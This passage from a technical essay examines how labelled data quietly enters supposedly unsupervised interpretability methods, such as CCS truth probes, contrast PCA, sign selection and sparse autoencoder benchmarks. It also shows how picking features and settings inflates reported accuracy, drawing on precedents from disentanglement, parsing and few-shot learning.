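The search used only training examples, so it didn't inflate the test accuracy. But it does mean the whole procedure can't be called unsupervised, as Fry and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations. They suggest that a few labelled examples might be enough to set λ, or that one value might work for many datasets. The second idea looks doubtful from their results, since the most accurate λ was often close to 0 or close to 1. Anyone with 600 labelled examples of the task could instead fit a probe to them directly, which here raised accuracy by another 11 points (last column).

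### Larger sweeps

VINC-S, EleutherAI's extension of contrast PCA, weights four terms. The first rewards a wide spread of scores, the second similar scores for paraphrases of a statement, and the third opposite scores for the two halves of a pair. The fourth explicitly uses labels, and rewards a large distance between the average true statement and the average false one. Contrast PCA is the special case with equal weights on spread and opposition and zero on the other two. Using only the fourth term gives the difference in means.

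EleutherAI swept over mixtures of these weights on 12 tasks, fitting probes on Alice's easy questions and measuring AUROC on Bob's hard ones. The average of 0.648 given earlier for the best versions was the result for the settings that included the spread term and left out the opposition term, rather than for a single mixture, so picking the best point from the sweep probably inflated it very little.

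But EleutherAI learned that those were the right terms to include from labels on Bob's hard questions, which stand for the questions that nobody can answer. It had originally suspected that the spread term, which seemed unprincipled, was useless, and had expected paraphrases to help. Someone who set the weights from theory alone might well have dropped the most useful term. Even with labels to guide the choice, EleutherAI found only small effects and called the empirical side of the project largely unsuccessful.

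An experimenter can also end up choosing among many candidates without tuning a weight. One comparison of truth probes on Llama-2-13b-chat combined eight algorithms, 18 training datasets and ten layers, producing about 1,500 probes, and tested each on all 18 datasets. To pick a winner, the experimenter compared probes two at a time on labelled validation questions, leaving out any dataset that either probe was trained on. The winner was a difference-in-means probe from layer 21, which was also fitted with labels. On separate test questions, it recovered an average of 92.8% of the accuracy available on each dataset.

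Picking one probe out of 1,440 takes about 10.5 bits of information. The separate test questions remove the luck in the winner's score on these datasets, but the aim was to find a probe that carries over to unfamiliar datasets. Every dataset in the final test, except the one the probe trained on, had already been used to choose the winner. A fair test would need a nineteenth dataset. Better evidence is that 36% of the probes from layer 13 onwards recovered more than 80% of the accuracy, because that figure doesn't depend on the winner. Probes with settings close to the winner's did nearly as well.

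### Three earlier cases

This problem arose in other parts of machine learning before it arose in interpretability. Locatello and colleagues, who proved that disentanglement is impossible without further assumptions, also studied how people choose among disentanglement models in practice. They trained six methods on seven image datasets, with six settings for each method and 50 seeds for each setting, giving more than 12,000 models. They scored every model against the true factors behind the images.

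The choice of method explained 37% of the variance in these scores on average. Method and setting together explained 59%, and the remaining 41% was due to the seed. A good run with a bad setting often scored higher than a bad run with a good setting.

Locatello and colleagues then looked for ways to pick a good model without labels. Training measures such as reconstruction error showed no clear relationship with the scores. Next they found the best setting on a labelled dataset and tried it on another. They counted how often the resulting model did at least as well as one picked at random, which should happen about half the time if the setting didn't help. This happened 80.7% of the time on the same dataset with a new seed, 59.3% on a different dataset, and 54.9% when both the dataset and the scoring method were different. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*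 (2020) concludes that they found no way to tell good runs from bad without supervision.

This suggests that settings tuned on easy questions may not work on hard ones, although those models were a different kind of network with a different goal. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) adds that a high score from some setting and seed proves only that a good model exists, and doesn't help anyone find it. The best CCS run on RTE is an example of this.

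The second case is parsing, the task of dividing a sentence into nested phrases. Unsupervised parsers learn from plain text, but their developers often used correct parses to choose settings or decide when to stop training. In *On the Role of Supervision in Unsupervised Constituency Parsing*, Shi, Livescu and Gimpel (2020) compared this with training a supervised parser on the same labelled sentences. They tuned four unsupervised parsers with 0, 15, 55 or 1,700 labelled sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*. When they had no labels, they chose settings using measures such as how well the model predicted the text. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of proposed phrases that are correct with the share of correct phrases found.

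| Labelled sentences | ON-LSTM | DIORA | PRPN | Compound PCFG | Supervised parser | Supervised parser, improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.0 | 46.6 | 42.4 | 39.2 | – | – |
| 15 | 51.5 | 47.7 | 44.6 | 39.2 | 42.1 | 53.4 |
| 55 | 51.1 | 47.6 | 44.7 | 39.2 | 55.5 | 61.2 |
| 1,700 | 52.0 | 48.0 | 44.9 | 39.2 | 81.2 | 85.1 |

The improved version also trains on its own predictions and on sentences made by swapping phrases between the labelled ones. With 15 labelled sentences, it already beats every unsupervised parser.

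Tuning with labels made little difference to three of the unsupervised parsers, but it moved ON-LSTM from last place to first. Fifteen labeled sentences were enough to get nearly all the benefit. This may be because tuning only has to choose among a few settings, while a supervised parser can keep learning from every new example. Shi and colleagues recommend either tuning without labels or using as few as possible and comparing the result with a supervised parser given the same labels.

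Shi and colleagues also found that vocabulary size, which few people had thought of as a setting, may affect results. Compound PCFG did much worse in their experiments than in its original paper, and the only major difference was that they kept 35,000 different words instead of the most frequent 10,000. Someone who checked only the listed settings for hidden supervision would miss a choice like this.

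They acknowledge that the unsupervised parsers might be producing good parses that break the annotators' conventions. This possibility is important for truth probes because tuning on human answers can favour a probe that tracks popular belief over one that tracks truth, as in the earlier example with layers 14 and 25.

The third case is few-shot learning, in which a language model learns a task from a handful of examples. Researchers often chose the wording of the prompt using many more labelled examples than they gave the model. In *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021) tested nine models, with 82 million to 175 billion parameters, on facts such as where Dante was born. For each of 41 kinds of fact, they chose among about twelve wordings using only five examples, for instance by checking how well the model predicted each example from the other four.

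Wordings chosen this way were 5 to 7 percentage points less accurate than the best ones, which earlier work had usually used. For the largest model, the procedure found the best wording 21% of the time, compared with 9% for random guessing. With ADAPET, a method that trains the model on the examples, choosing the settings without extra labels lowered performance by 2 to 10%.

Some earlier papers said they used no extra labels because they set everything by an educated guess. Perez and colleagues doubt this, because it's hard to see how anyone designed such sophisticated methods without checking what worked. The same doubt applies to default settings. A researcher who copies a learning rate from an earlier paper doesn't look at any labels, but someone may have used labels to find that rate.

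Shi et al. and Perez et al. both support comparing a method that used labels for tuning with a supervised method that gets the same labels. Defenders of unsupervised probes can reply that parsers and few-shot learners were meant to save labels, while truth probes are meant to work where no labels exist. That is a fair objection to comparing the methods only on questions people can answer, so the comparison should give both methods labels for easy questions and test them on hard ones. EleutherAI's sweep comes close to this. The best settings scored 0.648 and the difference-in-means probe scored 0.63, but those settings were chosen by their results on the hard questions, an advantage the difference-in-means probe did not have.

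### Choosing a dictionary that contains the expected concepts

SAEs require more choices than probes, because researchers can't use the training loss to choose the width or the sparsity. They also have to choose among architectures, which differ mainly in how they determine which latents are active. A researcher might train dozens of SAEs on the same activations and then need a way to choose one.

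Benchmarks offer a way to choose among settings and runs. For *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) trained more than 200 SAEs with seven architectures, three widths from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, and between 20 and 1,000 latents active per token. They scored the SAEs on eight measures, most of which require somebody to supply a concept. Sparse probing, for example, takes texts labelled for a concept such as sentiment, finds the latent whose average activation differs most between positive and negative texts, and tests how well that latent alone can classify new texts. Another measure tests for latents that detect a word's first letter. A third checks whether changing some latents can make the model say that Paris is in Japan while still saying that people in Paris speak French.

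These scores are highest for the dictionary that best recovers the concepts on the researchers' list. Suppose a model has 10,000 features and a benchmark covers 50 of them. One dictionary recovers all 50 plus 3,000 others, while a second recovers 45 plus 6,000 others. The first scores higher on the benchmark. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their labelled measures examine only a fraction of each SAE's latents.

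This mainly weakens the prominence claim. If developers chose an architecture because it isolates sentiment in a single latent, it's less impressive when a user of that SAE finds a sentiment latent. But choosing one of 200 SAEs provides fewer than eight bits of information, too few to specify the contents of thousands of latents. The labels favour one kind of dictionary over another, and the latents still have to be learned in training.

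Board games offer a more complete list of concepts. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) uses language models trained on written records of Othello and chess games. The chess model learned from 16 million human games without being given the rules, and 99.8% of the moves it predicts are legal. Earlier work had shown that probes can read the state of the board from such models' activations. Researchers can compute the correct state of every square after every move and check an SAE's latents against it. This avoids judgements such as whether a review is positive, but researchers still decide that the latents ought to represent the state of each square. A model might organise a chess position differently, for example by which pieces are under attack.

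It's also unclear how well these benchmarks distinguish a better SAE from a worse one. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) tested six of SAEBench's measures. Two of them, which remove latents and check the effect on labelled classifiers, performed badly. With 500 latents removed, both gave SAEs lower scores as training went on.

Chanin also trained 35 SAEs on artificial activations built from 16,384 known features. One of the two faulty measures ranked a perfect dictionary below 11 of the trained ones. Sparse probing did much better. For features the SAEs should have learned, its scores tended to rise with how closely the SAEs' directions matched the true ones (rank correlations of 0.48 to 0.87, depending on the task and the number of latents). This supports using labelled concepts as a sample of all the features. But the sample here was random, while benchmark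 writers list the concepts that occur to them.

When SAEs differ only slightly, the seed can determine which one scores best. Chanin trained four variants of one architecture from three seeds each. On several measures, each seed gave a different best variant, and only seven of 34 scores could reliably tell the variants apart. A developer who picks a variant after running such a benchmark once has used labels, but might have done as well by picking at random. In that case, the labels explain little about the dictionary, and there is little evidence that the chosen variant is better.

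### Choosing SAE settings without labels

The usual label-free approach is to compare reconstruction with sparsity. Developers often measure reconstruction by replacing the model's activations with the SAE's version and checking how much worse the model gets at predicting text:

loss recovered = (H* − H₀) / (H − H₀)

H is the model's normal prediction loss, H* is its loss with the reconstructed activations, and H₀ is its loss with the activations set to zero. If these are 2.0, 2.4 and 10.0, zeroing the activations raises the loss by 8.0, and the SAE recovers 7.6 of that, or 95%. Between two SAEs with the same number of active latents, the one that recovers more is considered better.

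This isn't enough, because an SAE with unlimited width could give every possible activation its own latent. It would then reconstruct everything perfectly with one active latent at a time, but explain nothing. Karvonen and colleagues found a milder version of this problem in practice. With fewer than 100 active latents, the Matryoshka architecture, which learns broad and detailed features together, came fifth of seven on this comparison. Yet it was best on five of the eight measures in the range people typically use, or three if we exclude the two measures that Chanin later advised against.

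Choosing the width of an SAE poses a similar problem. For most architectures, wider SAEs reconstructed activations better but separated concepts less well. A developer who chose by reconstruction would pick the widest SAE, even though the narrowest might separate concepts best.

Two recent papers try to choose settings by other label-free criteria. *Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026), which trains SAEs on images, chooses the weight of an extra sparsity penalty by reconstruction and by a score for whether each latent responds to a single kind of thing. It then uses the same images, now with their labels, to measure how well latents match known classes. The paper argues that this is not leakage because the labels played no part in choosing the weight. The claim about the labels is correct, but the final scores could still be slightly inflated, since a weight that happens to give unusually clean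 latents on these images may also make them match the known classes unusually well.

*Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) argues that the number of latents active per token has a correct value, and isn't just a trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction. If the number is too low, the SAE mixes correlated features to improve its reconstruction, much as the "French legal text" latent did in the earlier example. If it is too high, the SAE finds other solutions that also mix features. The paper proposes a label-free measure to guide the search for the right number, and this measure finds the correct value in toy models with known features.

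For SAEs trained on real language models, the number of active latents the rule picks matches the number that performs best on sparse probing. By this standard, most SAEs in common use have too few active latents. Developers can follow the rule without labels, but the evidence that it works on real models comes from concepts that people listed and labelled. Anyone using it to look for unknown features has to assume that the same number suits those features too.

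## Deciding which end of a direction means true

A finished direction scores each question and splits the questions into two groups, one above zero and one below. If the method has found truth, the right answer is "Yes" in one group and "No" in the other. But the fit doesn't show which group is which, because CCS and contrast PCA meet their objectives just as well with every answer reversed. Researchers have to choose the sign themselves, and almost all of them use labels to do it.

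Burns and colleagues measure test-set accuracy with each end of the direction treated as true and report the higher figure, which they say is for simplicity. Farquhar and colleagues call this step "truth-disambiguation" and use it for CCS, contrast PCA and k-means. Canavan and colleagues do the same but maximise AUROC instead of accuracy. Zou and colleagues use binary labels to decide whether to multiply the LAT vector by +1 or −1. For VINC-S, EleutherAI picks the sign that gives the higher AUROC on a set of labelled examples, and for contrast PCA it suggests using the training set.

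Each of these rules takes one bit from the labels. It matters more whether the same labels are also used to compute the score. If a researcher sets the sign on one group of questions and keeps it for another, a sign that is wrong for the second group will lower the score there. The score can't reveal this kind of error if she sets the sign on the test questions themselves.

### How the rule changes scores

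If a direction answers a share a of the test questions correctly, its reverse answers 1 − a correctly, and the rule of Burns and colleagues reports whichever is larger. Even pure guessing benefits. Someone who tosses a coin for each of n questions will land a little above or below 50%, and the rule counts both as above. The average reported score is roughly

50 + 40/√n per cent

Choosing the better-scoring sign raises a random direction's accuracy by an average of 2 points on a test set of 400 questions, 2.8 points on 200, and 8 points on 25. Nine of the ten datasets in the CCS paper have test sets of 400 questions, and the tenth, COPA, has 200. Luck with the sign therefore explains very little of the paper's average accuracy of 71.2%. A direction that really is right 70% of the time would almost never need its sign flipped on 400 questions.

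More seriously, the rule hides bad results. A direction that is right 30% of the time is reported as 70% accurate. On 400 questions, 30% is eight standard deviations below chance, so the direction must be tracking something negatively correlated with the truth in those texts. That would be worth knowing, but in the table it looks the same as an ordinary success.

Probes do sometimes score below chance. Labels fix a probe's sign during training, so these failures are visible in labelled probes, and earlier sections included two. The truth probe fitted only on exchanges with allies had an AUROC of 0.006 on exchanges with rivals, which the rule would have turned into 0.994. Moving one lie-detection probe to a later layer lowered its score on one test to 0.170, which would have become 0.830. Schouten and Bloem's worst CCS run on RTE was right 45% of the time, which the rule would have reported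 as 55%.

One of the main findings about Alice also depends on using the same sign for every topic. Nearly half of the CCS probes on Chinchilla gave Alice's wrong answer on texts about companies but did well on other topics. If Farquhar and colleagues had chosen the sign separately for the company texts, a probe that was consistently wrong about companies would have appeared to be accurate.

The rule also makes some comparisons between methods uneven. Canavan and colleagues tested CCS and contrast PCA alongside a probe trained on labeled comparisons of numbers. The probe keeps the sign it learned from those labels, so it can score below 0.5 on a new task, whereas the rule prevents CCS and contrast PCA from doing so.

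They make an exception for labelled probes whose training examples all have the same label, and choose the sign of those by AUROC as well. They say they do this to make the comparison with random directions fair, but the training set couldn't determine the sign of these probes anyway. When every training solution is correct, normalisation subtracts what the solutions share and centres their scores on zero, which leaves no indication of which side an incorrect solution would fall on.

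The same problem affects their finding that CCS and contrast PCA still rank solutions well after training only on incorrect ones. AUROC compares positive examples with negative ones, so the labels that set the sign must have included both kinds. Someone who had only incorrect solutions could not have told whether the resulting ranking was good or reversed.

### Directions that reverse between datasets

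Choosing the sign separately for each test set matters most for claims about transfer. Suppose a direction is right 92% of the time on product reviews, 88% on news topics and 12% on negated statements. With the same sign for all three datasets, its average accuracy is 64%, and the reversal on negations is visible. With a separately chosen sign for each dataset, accuracy on negations becomes 88%, the average rises to 89%, and the direction looks like a general representation of truth.

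Burns and colleagues rely on transfer as their main evidence that CCS finds something related to truth in general. They train and test on every pair of datasets, but they state their sign rule for "a given test set" and describe no separate rule for transfer. Taken literally, the rule lets a probe trained on Amazon reviews use one sign on film reviews and the opposite sign on news topics. That probe's average transfer accuracy of 71.8% would then show that the same line separates true from false in many datasets, but not that the same end of the line is the true one in all of them.

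Training on all the datasets together doesn't settle this either. The CCS loss doesn't fix the sign, so it allows a probe to score true texts high in one dataset and low in another. *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* reports that one probe trained on all the datasets does about as well as a separate probe for each, but it measures accuracy on each dataset separately. If the sign could change between datasets, that result doesn't show that the same end of the direction means true in all of them.

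Wholesale reversal seems unlikely, since most of these datasets ask for the right answer in similar, affirmative wording. One could easily check by setting the sign on the training dataset, keeping it for the other nine, and counting how many accuracies fall below 50%. This check should use a corrected version of the software, because *Bugs of the Initial Release of CCS* lists faults in the first public code, including a missing sigmoid in the probe.

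A direction that points toward true for one set of statements can point toward false for their negations. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) compared statements that place a city in a country with the same statements containing "not". True and false statements formed separate groups in both sets, but the direction from false to true sometimes differed between the sets, and in some models and layers the two directions were nearly opposite.

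One explanation Marks and Tegmark offer is that the model represents how closely a city and a country are associated. "Paris" and "France" are associated whether the sentence reads "Paris is in France" or "Paris is not in France", but the first is true and the second is false. A direction that tracks association would therefore match the truth for plain statements and reverse it for negated ones. Marks and Tegmark found better alignment in larger models, which suggests that these models also represent something closer to truth.

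Levinstein and Herrmann tested CCS on negations in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023). Their probes reached a low loss but did not reliably separate true statements from false ones.

Whether a failure like this shows up depends on how the researcher groups the test questions. A direction might be right about 90% of plain statements and 10% of negated ones. If she puts equal numbers of both into one test set, the accuracy is 50% with either sign, which reveals the failure. If she makes a separate test set for each kind and applies the rule to each set, she reports 90% accuracy on both.

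### Random directions under the same rule

A researcher can measure how much training improves a probe by comparing it with a random direction, provided both have their signs corrected in the same way. Every direction that is right 75% of the time has an opposite that is right 25% of the time, and a random draw is equally likely to produce either. Without sign correction, random directions therefore average 50% accuracy, whatever the activations contain. Comparing a sign-corrected CCS score with that 50% overstates the benefit of CCS training, because some of the difference comes from using labels to correct the sign.

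Roger gave untrained probes the same correction, and they averaged 75% on some easy datasets. If the test sets have 400 questions, luck accounts for only about 2 of the 25 points above chance. The rest must come from the activations, where true and false texts evidently lie so far apart that many directions separate them.

A two-dimensional example shows how this can happen. Suppose the "Yes" questions centre on a point three standard deviations from zero and the "No" questions on the opposite point. The best direction sorts nearly all the questions correctly, but a direction 80 degrees away still sorts 70% correctly once someone has chosen its sign. Real activations have thousands of dimensions, so a random direction sorts this well only if most of the variation lies in a few of them.

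The CCS co-author who replied to Roger in the comments agreed that random probes are a better baseline than 50%. The co-author interpreted the probes' success as further evidence that truth is salient, at least in UnifiedQA, a model trained to answer questions. That seems right, but it also makes CCS's high accuracy on these datasets less impressive.

On harder tasks, the choice of baseline can change the conclusion. *CCS on compound sentences* describes an experiment that trained probes on Llama 2 70B, using answers to TruthfulQA questions joined by "and". CCS reached 61.7% accuracy, modestly above 50%, but random directions reached 58.4%. The 3.3-point difference is smaller than the spread between runs, which was about 7 points for CCS and 6 for random directions, so training had achieved very little.

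Canavan and colleagues found a way to set most of the signs without labels when combining many random directions into an ensemble. They add the directions one at a time. A new direction gets a weight of 1 if it agrees with the current ensemble on more than half of the training examples, and −1 otherwise. This fixes the signs relative to one another, so 128 directions leave only one sign to choose, that of the whole ensemble. Choosing it still requires a label or some other information about which end is true.

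### Finding the sign by logic

In an appendix, Burns and colleagues propose a way to tell which group is true without looking up any answers. Suppose CCS has put two statements, A and B, in different groups. One should be true and the other false, so "A and B" is false and "A or B" is true. The group that CCS puts "A and B" in must therefore be the false one.

Testing a direction on statements joined by "and" can succeed where the CCS loss fails because "and", unlike negation, treats truth and falsehood differently. If A is true then "not A" is false, and swapping "true" and "false" everywhere gives an equally valid rule. But "A and B" is true only if both parts are true, and false if either part is false. Under a reversed labelling, "and" would behave like "or", which a researcher could notice.

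The argument depends on several assumptions. The first is that statements in different groups have opposite truth values. CCS makes many mistakes, so this is often untrue, but it matters little. Suppose a direction classifies each statement correctly with probability a, half the statements are true, and the errors are independent. Two statements from different groups are then both true with probability a(1 − a), so their conjunction is false with probability 1 − a(1 − a). At an accuracy of 71%, the conjunction is false 79% of the time. Even at 50%, where the groups are unrelated to truth, it is false 75% of the time, because most conjunctions of unrelated statements are false.

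Next, the model has to determine whether a compound statement is true, and there is good evidence that large models can do this. The table gives average accuracies in per cent from *CCS on compound sentences*, where half of the statements in every set are correct.

| Model and statements | Random directions | CCS trained on simple statements | CCS trained on the same kind | Probe fitted with labels |
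|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, simple | 60.2 | 75.9 | 75.9 | 97.9 |
| Llama 2, "and" | 58.4 | 74.8 | 61.7 | 97.4 |
| Llama 2, "or" | 56.4 | 63.8 | 61.5 | 97.2 |
| Llama 3, simple | 65.4 | 75.9 | 75.9 | 97.7 |
| Llama 3, "and" | 57.3 | 75.0 | 75.2 | 97.2 |
| Llama 3, "or" | 55.1 | 61.0 | 60.0 | 96.9 |

Labelled probes read the truth of compound statements almost as well as that of simple ones, so the information is there.

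The proposal also works only if the truth of compound statements lies along the direction that CCS found for simple ones, which is less certain. The second column of figures is encouraging for "and" statements, on which probes trained on simple statements do about as well as on simple ones, but they do much worse on "or" statements. Transfer from "and" statements to simple ones was poor in Llama 2, where probes trained on "and" statements got 60.5% of simple statements right, no better than random directions. In Llama 3, such probes got 74.3% right.

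The experimenter suspects that "or" did badly because it is ambiguous. It can mean "at least one" or "exactly one", and these differ when both parts are true. The proposal mostly avoids this ambiguity because it uses pairs with one true part and one false part, so "A or B" is true under either meaning.

Even weak transfer would be enough to find one sign. If 60% of conjunctions fell on the false side and their errors were independent, a majority vote over 100 of them would give the right answer about 97% of the time. But the proposal depends on the sign carrying over, and the table can't show that it does. Random directions average 50% unless somebody corrects their signs, so the 58.4% on "and" statements implies that the experimenter used the answers to choose the signs. If the CCS probes got the same correction on each set, a direction whose sign reversed between simple statements and conjunctions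 would still have scored 74.8%.

Normalisation creates a further difficulty. If a set contains only conjunctions expected to be false, subtracting the average removes the falsehood they share, as it does with any one-sided set. Using the averages from the simple statements instead would leave any effect of the longer wording in the scores. Adding the matching "or" statements balances true and false, but then the words "and" and "or" match the expected answers perfectly, so a difference between the two sets of scores may come from those words.

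One possible control needs no labels. When A and B come from the same group, they should be either both true or both false, so "A and B" and "A or B" should have the same truth value. Any difference between their scores would then measure only the effect of the words "and" and "or", and one could subtract it.

At least one team has tried the idea. *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model*, a 2023 machine-learning workshop paper by Bashkansky, Loughridge and Tang, reports using "conjunctive logic" to make CCS fully unsupervised. Its abstract doesn't give a figure for how often this picks the right sign.

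The author of *CCS on compound sentences* suggests putting the logic into the training loss instead, with a term such as

(p(A and B) − p(A) · p(B))²

One proposed term measures the difference between the probe's output for "A and B" and the product of its outputs for A and B. Adding it would break the symmetry between true and false. If the probe outputs 1 for A, 0 for B and 0 for "A and B", the term is zero. Reversing every output gives 0, 1 and 1, and the term rises to 1. However, the product is the correct probability only if A and B are independent, and the term was proposed as future work without being tested.

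### Whose truth does the logic find?

Even if the conjunction test worked perfectly, it would accept a direction that tracks somebody else's beliefs. If a minimally coherent Alice believes A and disbelieves B, she also disbelieves "A and B". The test would correctly identify which end of the direction means "Alice believes this", and a researcher who thought the direction tracked truth would have no reason to doubt it.

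Popular opinion also passes this test, even though a crowd can be much less coherent than a person. Suppose 60% of people believe A and 40% believe B. At most 40% can believe both, so most people don't believe "A and B". At least 60% believe one or the other, so most people believe "A or B". The same inequalities hold for any two probabilities on opposite sides of one half, so the test can't distinguish a model's own degrees of confidence from public opinion.

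The conjunction test should be better at ruling out features unrelated to belief. Whether a prompt ends in "Banana" or "Shed" doesn't follow logical rules, and joining a pleasant statement to an unpleasant one has no obvious effect on pleasantness. If conjunctions split about evenly between the two sides, that would be a useful warning that the feature may not be belief, and checking for it would require no labels.

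Collin Burns, the first author of the CCS paper, expects the problem of other people's beliefs to arise. In a post on how CCS might contribute to AI alignment, Burns guesses that current models represent only roughly what a human would say is true, while future ones may also represent what they themselves take to be true. Burns hopes that a model will contain only a few such truth-like features, so that a few more bits of information would identify the right one. Choosing among four candidates, for example, would take two bits, plus one for the sign. The conjunction test could supply the sign, but it could not choose among candidates that are each a coherent set of beliefs, because they would all pass it equally well.

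### Is one bit worth worrying about?

A defender of CCS can argue that this problem is minor because only one bit of information is missing. CCS does the hard part by sorting hundreds of questions into two groups, and people can then check a few easy ones to see which group means true. The co-author who replied to Roger takes a similar view, describing CCS as a way of clustering examples and saying that what matters is how accurate the clusters are.

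A small number of labelled questions is enough to choose the sign of any direction worth using. If a direction is right on 95% of easy questions, a majority vote over three labelled ones gives the correct sign 99% of the time. If it is right on 70%, a vote over fifteen gives the correct sign 95% of the time. At 55%, the same reliability takes about 270 labelled questions, but hardly anyone would want to rely on such a direction.

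A researcher who does this can no longer claim that the procedure uses no labels, but she can still claim that it needs only a handful, for questions people can answer, which is nearly as useful. She has to assume that the sign stays the same on questions people can't answer, and EleutherAI's results give this some support. If the sign comes from the training set, as EleutherAI suggests for contrast PCA, then it comes from Alice's easy questions, and contrast PCA still averaged 0.611 on Bob's hard ones. That average would have been below 0.5 if the sign had usually reversed, but the sign could have reversed on a few of the 12 tasks.

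The assumption could fail if the hard questions take a different form from the easy ones. For example, Marks and Tegmark's work suggests that labels for plain statements may give the wrong sign for negated ones. A researcher can guard against this fairly easily by writing easy questions in the same form as the hard ones and checking the sign on those.

A direction that tracks popular belief is harder to guard against. Suppose popular belief is right about 95% of the easy questions but only 20% of the hard ones, perhaps because most people are misled about the hard ones. If we choose the sign using the easy questions, "popular" will mean "true", and the direction will get 80% of the hard questions wrong. Neither sign would make it a truth direction. But if somebody later found the answers and applied the rule of Burns and colleagues to the hard questions as a test set, they would report an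 accuracy of 80%, which would hide the evidence that the direction had been tracking a misconception.

The co-author suggests including superhuman examples in the unlabelled training data, since CCS doesn't need their answers. But each retraining produces a new direction whose sign nobody has checked. Someone who trains only on hard questions has to score some easy ones with the new probe to find out which end means true, and they can't find out this way if the probe performs at chance on the easy ones.

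## Picking which dictionary features to report

An SAE has thousands or millions of latents, and a paper can show only a few. Picking one latent out of 16,384, a common dictionary size, takes 14 bits of information, and labels or expectations usually guide the choice. Davies and Khakzar compare the same problem for individual neurons to finding a needle in a haystack, and note that researchers have no generally accepted way to decide which neurons to examine more closely.

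### How researchers find the latents they show

The quickest way to pick latents is to run a prompt about the expected concept and see which ones activate. A researcher interested in deception might give the model a story about a character who lies, list the most active latents at the word "lied", and drop the ones that seem to respond to names or punctuation. She needs no dataset, but she has in effect labelled the prompt by writing it. She will also miss any latent that none of her prompts activates, even if it matters to the model.

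With more examples, a researcher can rank the latents by how well they separate labelled classes. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) ranks them by the difference in average activation between the two classes and keeps only the top few. SAEBench uses the same ranking for sparse probing.

Researchers can also keep the latents whose steering effect looks right. To steer a model, they fix one latent at a chosen value while the model writes, leave the other latents alone, and add back the part of the activation the SAE failed to reconstruct. If the model starts mentioning bridges, they keep the latent as a bridge latent. This is evidence that the latent affects what the model writes, which a ranking can't provide. But somebody still has to decide which effect counts as right, and the latent may have other effects. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*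 (2024) concludes that the latents behind a model's refusals may be entangled with its general capabilities.

The best-known search of this kind is Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), which trained dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then a production model. In the largest dictionary, 65% of the latents never fired on a sample of ten million tokens, which leaves about 12 million live ones. *Scaling Monosemanticity* reports some latents related to backdoors in code, bias, deception, power-seeking, sycophancy and bioweapons, all of which already worried AI safety researchers. A search for latents related to gardening would probably have succeeded too, so the results show that the dictionary contains latents for concepts people expected, but not that those concepts are especially prominent in the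 model.

Templeton and colleagues warn readers not to make too much of the mere existence of such latents, since knowing about lies is different from lying. They also say they chose the first four latents they examine, including the one for the Golden Gate Bridge, because these were easy to interpret, and that the four aren't representative of the whole dictionary.

*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that Anthropic measured how often a concept is present when its latent fires, but not how often an SAE finds an important concept. The critic took 22 safety-relevant latents from the smallest dictionary and found related ones in the largest for only seven. This count may be slightly too low, because a wider dictionary can split one latent into several narrower ones, and it depends on one reader's judgement of which latents are related. But *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*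 (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) reports that SAEs recovered only 9% of the true features in artificial data where those features were known. A failed search for a deception latent therefore doesn't show that the model has no representation of deception.

### How well a meaningless latent can do

Suppose a researcher has 100 texts, 50 that involve a concept and 50 that don't. Suppose also that none of her 16,384 latents has anything to do with the concept, and that their activations are independent of one another. She ranks them by AUROC. For a latent that is pure noise, AUROC averages 0.5, with a standard deviation of

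√((50 + 50 + 1) / (12 × 50 × 50)) ≈ 0.058

The highest of 16,384 such scores typically lies almost four standard deviations above the average, so the best latent has an AUROC of about 0.73. Nearly 80 latents score above 0.65. If she tested the best one as though she had looked at no others, she would typically get a P value of about 0.00005.

Combining latents makes this much worse. The ten best noise latents each have an AUROC of roughly 0.7 on these texts. If she averages them, the AUROC rises to about 0.95, because their errors are independent and partly cancel.

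She then tests the same latents on 100 new texts without picking again. The best latent and the ten-latent combination each have an AUROC of 0.5 on average again. The chance that the best latent reaches 0.73 a second time is less than one in 10,000.

The number of texts matters more than the number of latents. With 20 texts, the best of the 16,384 latents has an AUROC of about 0.96, and some latent separates the two classes perfectly about one time in twelve. With 1,000 texts, the best AUROC is only 0.57. If she keeps the 100 texts but searches 12 million latents, the number that were live in Anthropic's largest dictionary, the best AUROC rises only from 0.73 to about 0.80.

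Real latents fire rarely, and a latent that fires on none of the texts can't separate them. If the researcher reads activations at only one token from each text, there may be far fewer than 16,384 candidate latents. There will be many more if she takes each latent's maximum over a long text. As with layers, repeating the search with shuffled labels shows how much chance can raise the best score.

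### A small search in practice

In *When Language Describes the Impossible*, Lee (2026) gives an unusually frank account of such a search. The August study examines how the model Gemma 3 4B represents contradictions and paradoxes. Lee used 17 philosophical cases, such as the barber who shaves all and only the villagers who don't shave themselves. Each case had four wordings and one coherent control, for a total of 85 prompts. Lee sorted the prompts into four expected classes: coherent, contradictory, paradoxical and underdetermined.

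Lee then picked two of an SAE's 16,384 latents for each class. A latent had to fire on at least 5% of the class's prompts, have its highest average activation in that class, and stand out compared with the other classes. Lee used the same 85 prompts to pick and display the latents. Lee calls this an "in-sample exploration" and gives no P values. Lee presents the latents as candidates for further study and says the paper hasn't established that "paradox neurons" exist.

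This caution is justified. One of the latents, number 753, fired on three of the 32 paradox prompts and on none of the other 53. If a latent fires on three prompts at random, the probability that all three are paradoxes is

(32 × 31 × 30) / (85 × 84 × 83) ≈ 0.05

So if 100 latents fired on exactly three prompts, about five of them would look like paradox latents by chance. If only two latents fired on exactly three prompts, latent 753 would be more interesting. Lee doesn't say how many did. An average of 10.9 latents fired per prompt, so at most about 930 of the 16,384 can have fired at all.

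The prompts also aren't independent. Of the 17 cases, 8 are paradoxes, and a latent that responds to the wording of the barber case could fire on three of its four versions. It would then look like a paradox latent even if it mainly responded to mentions of shaving.

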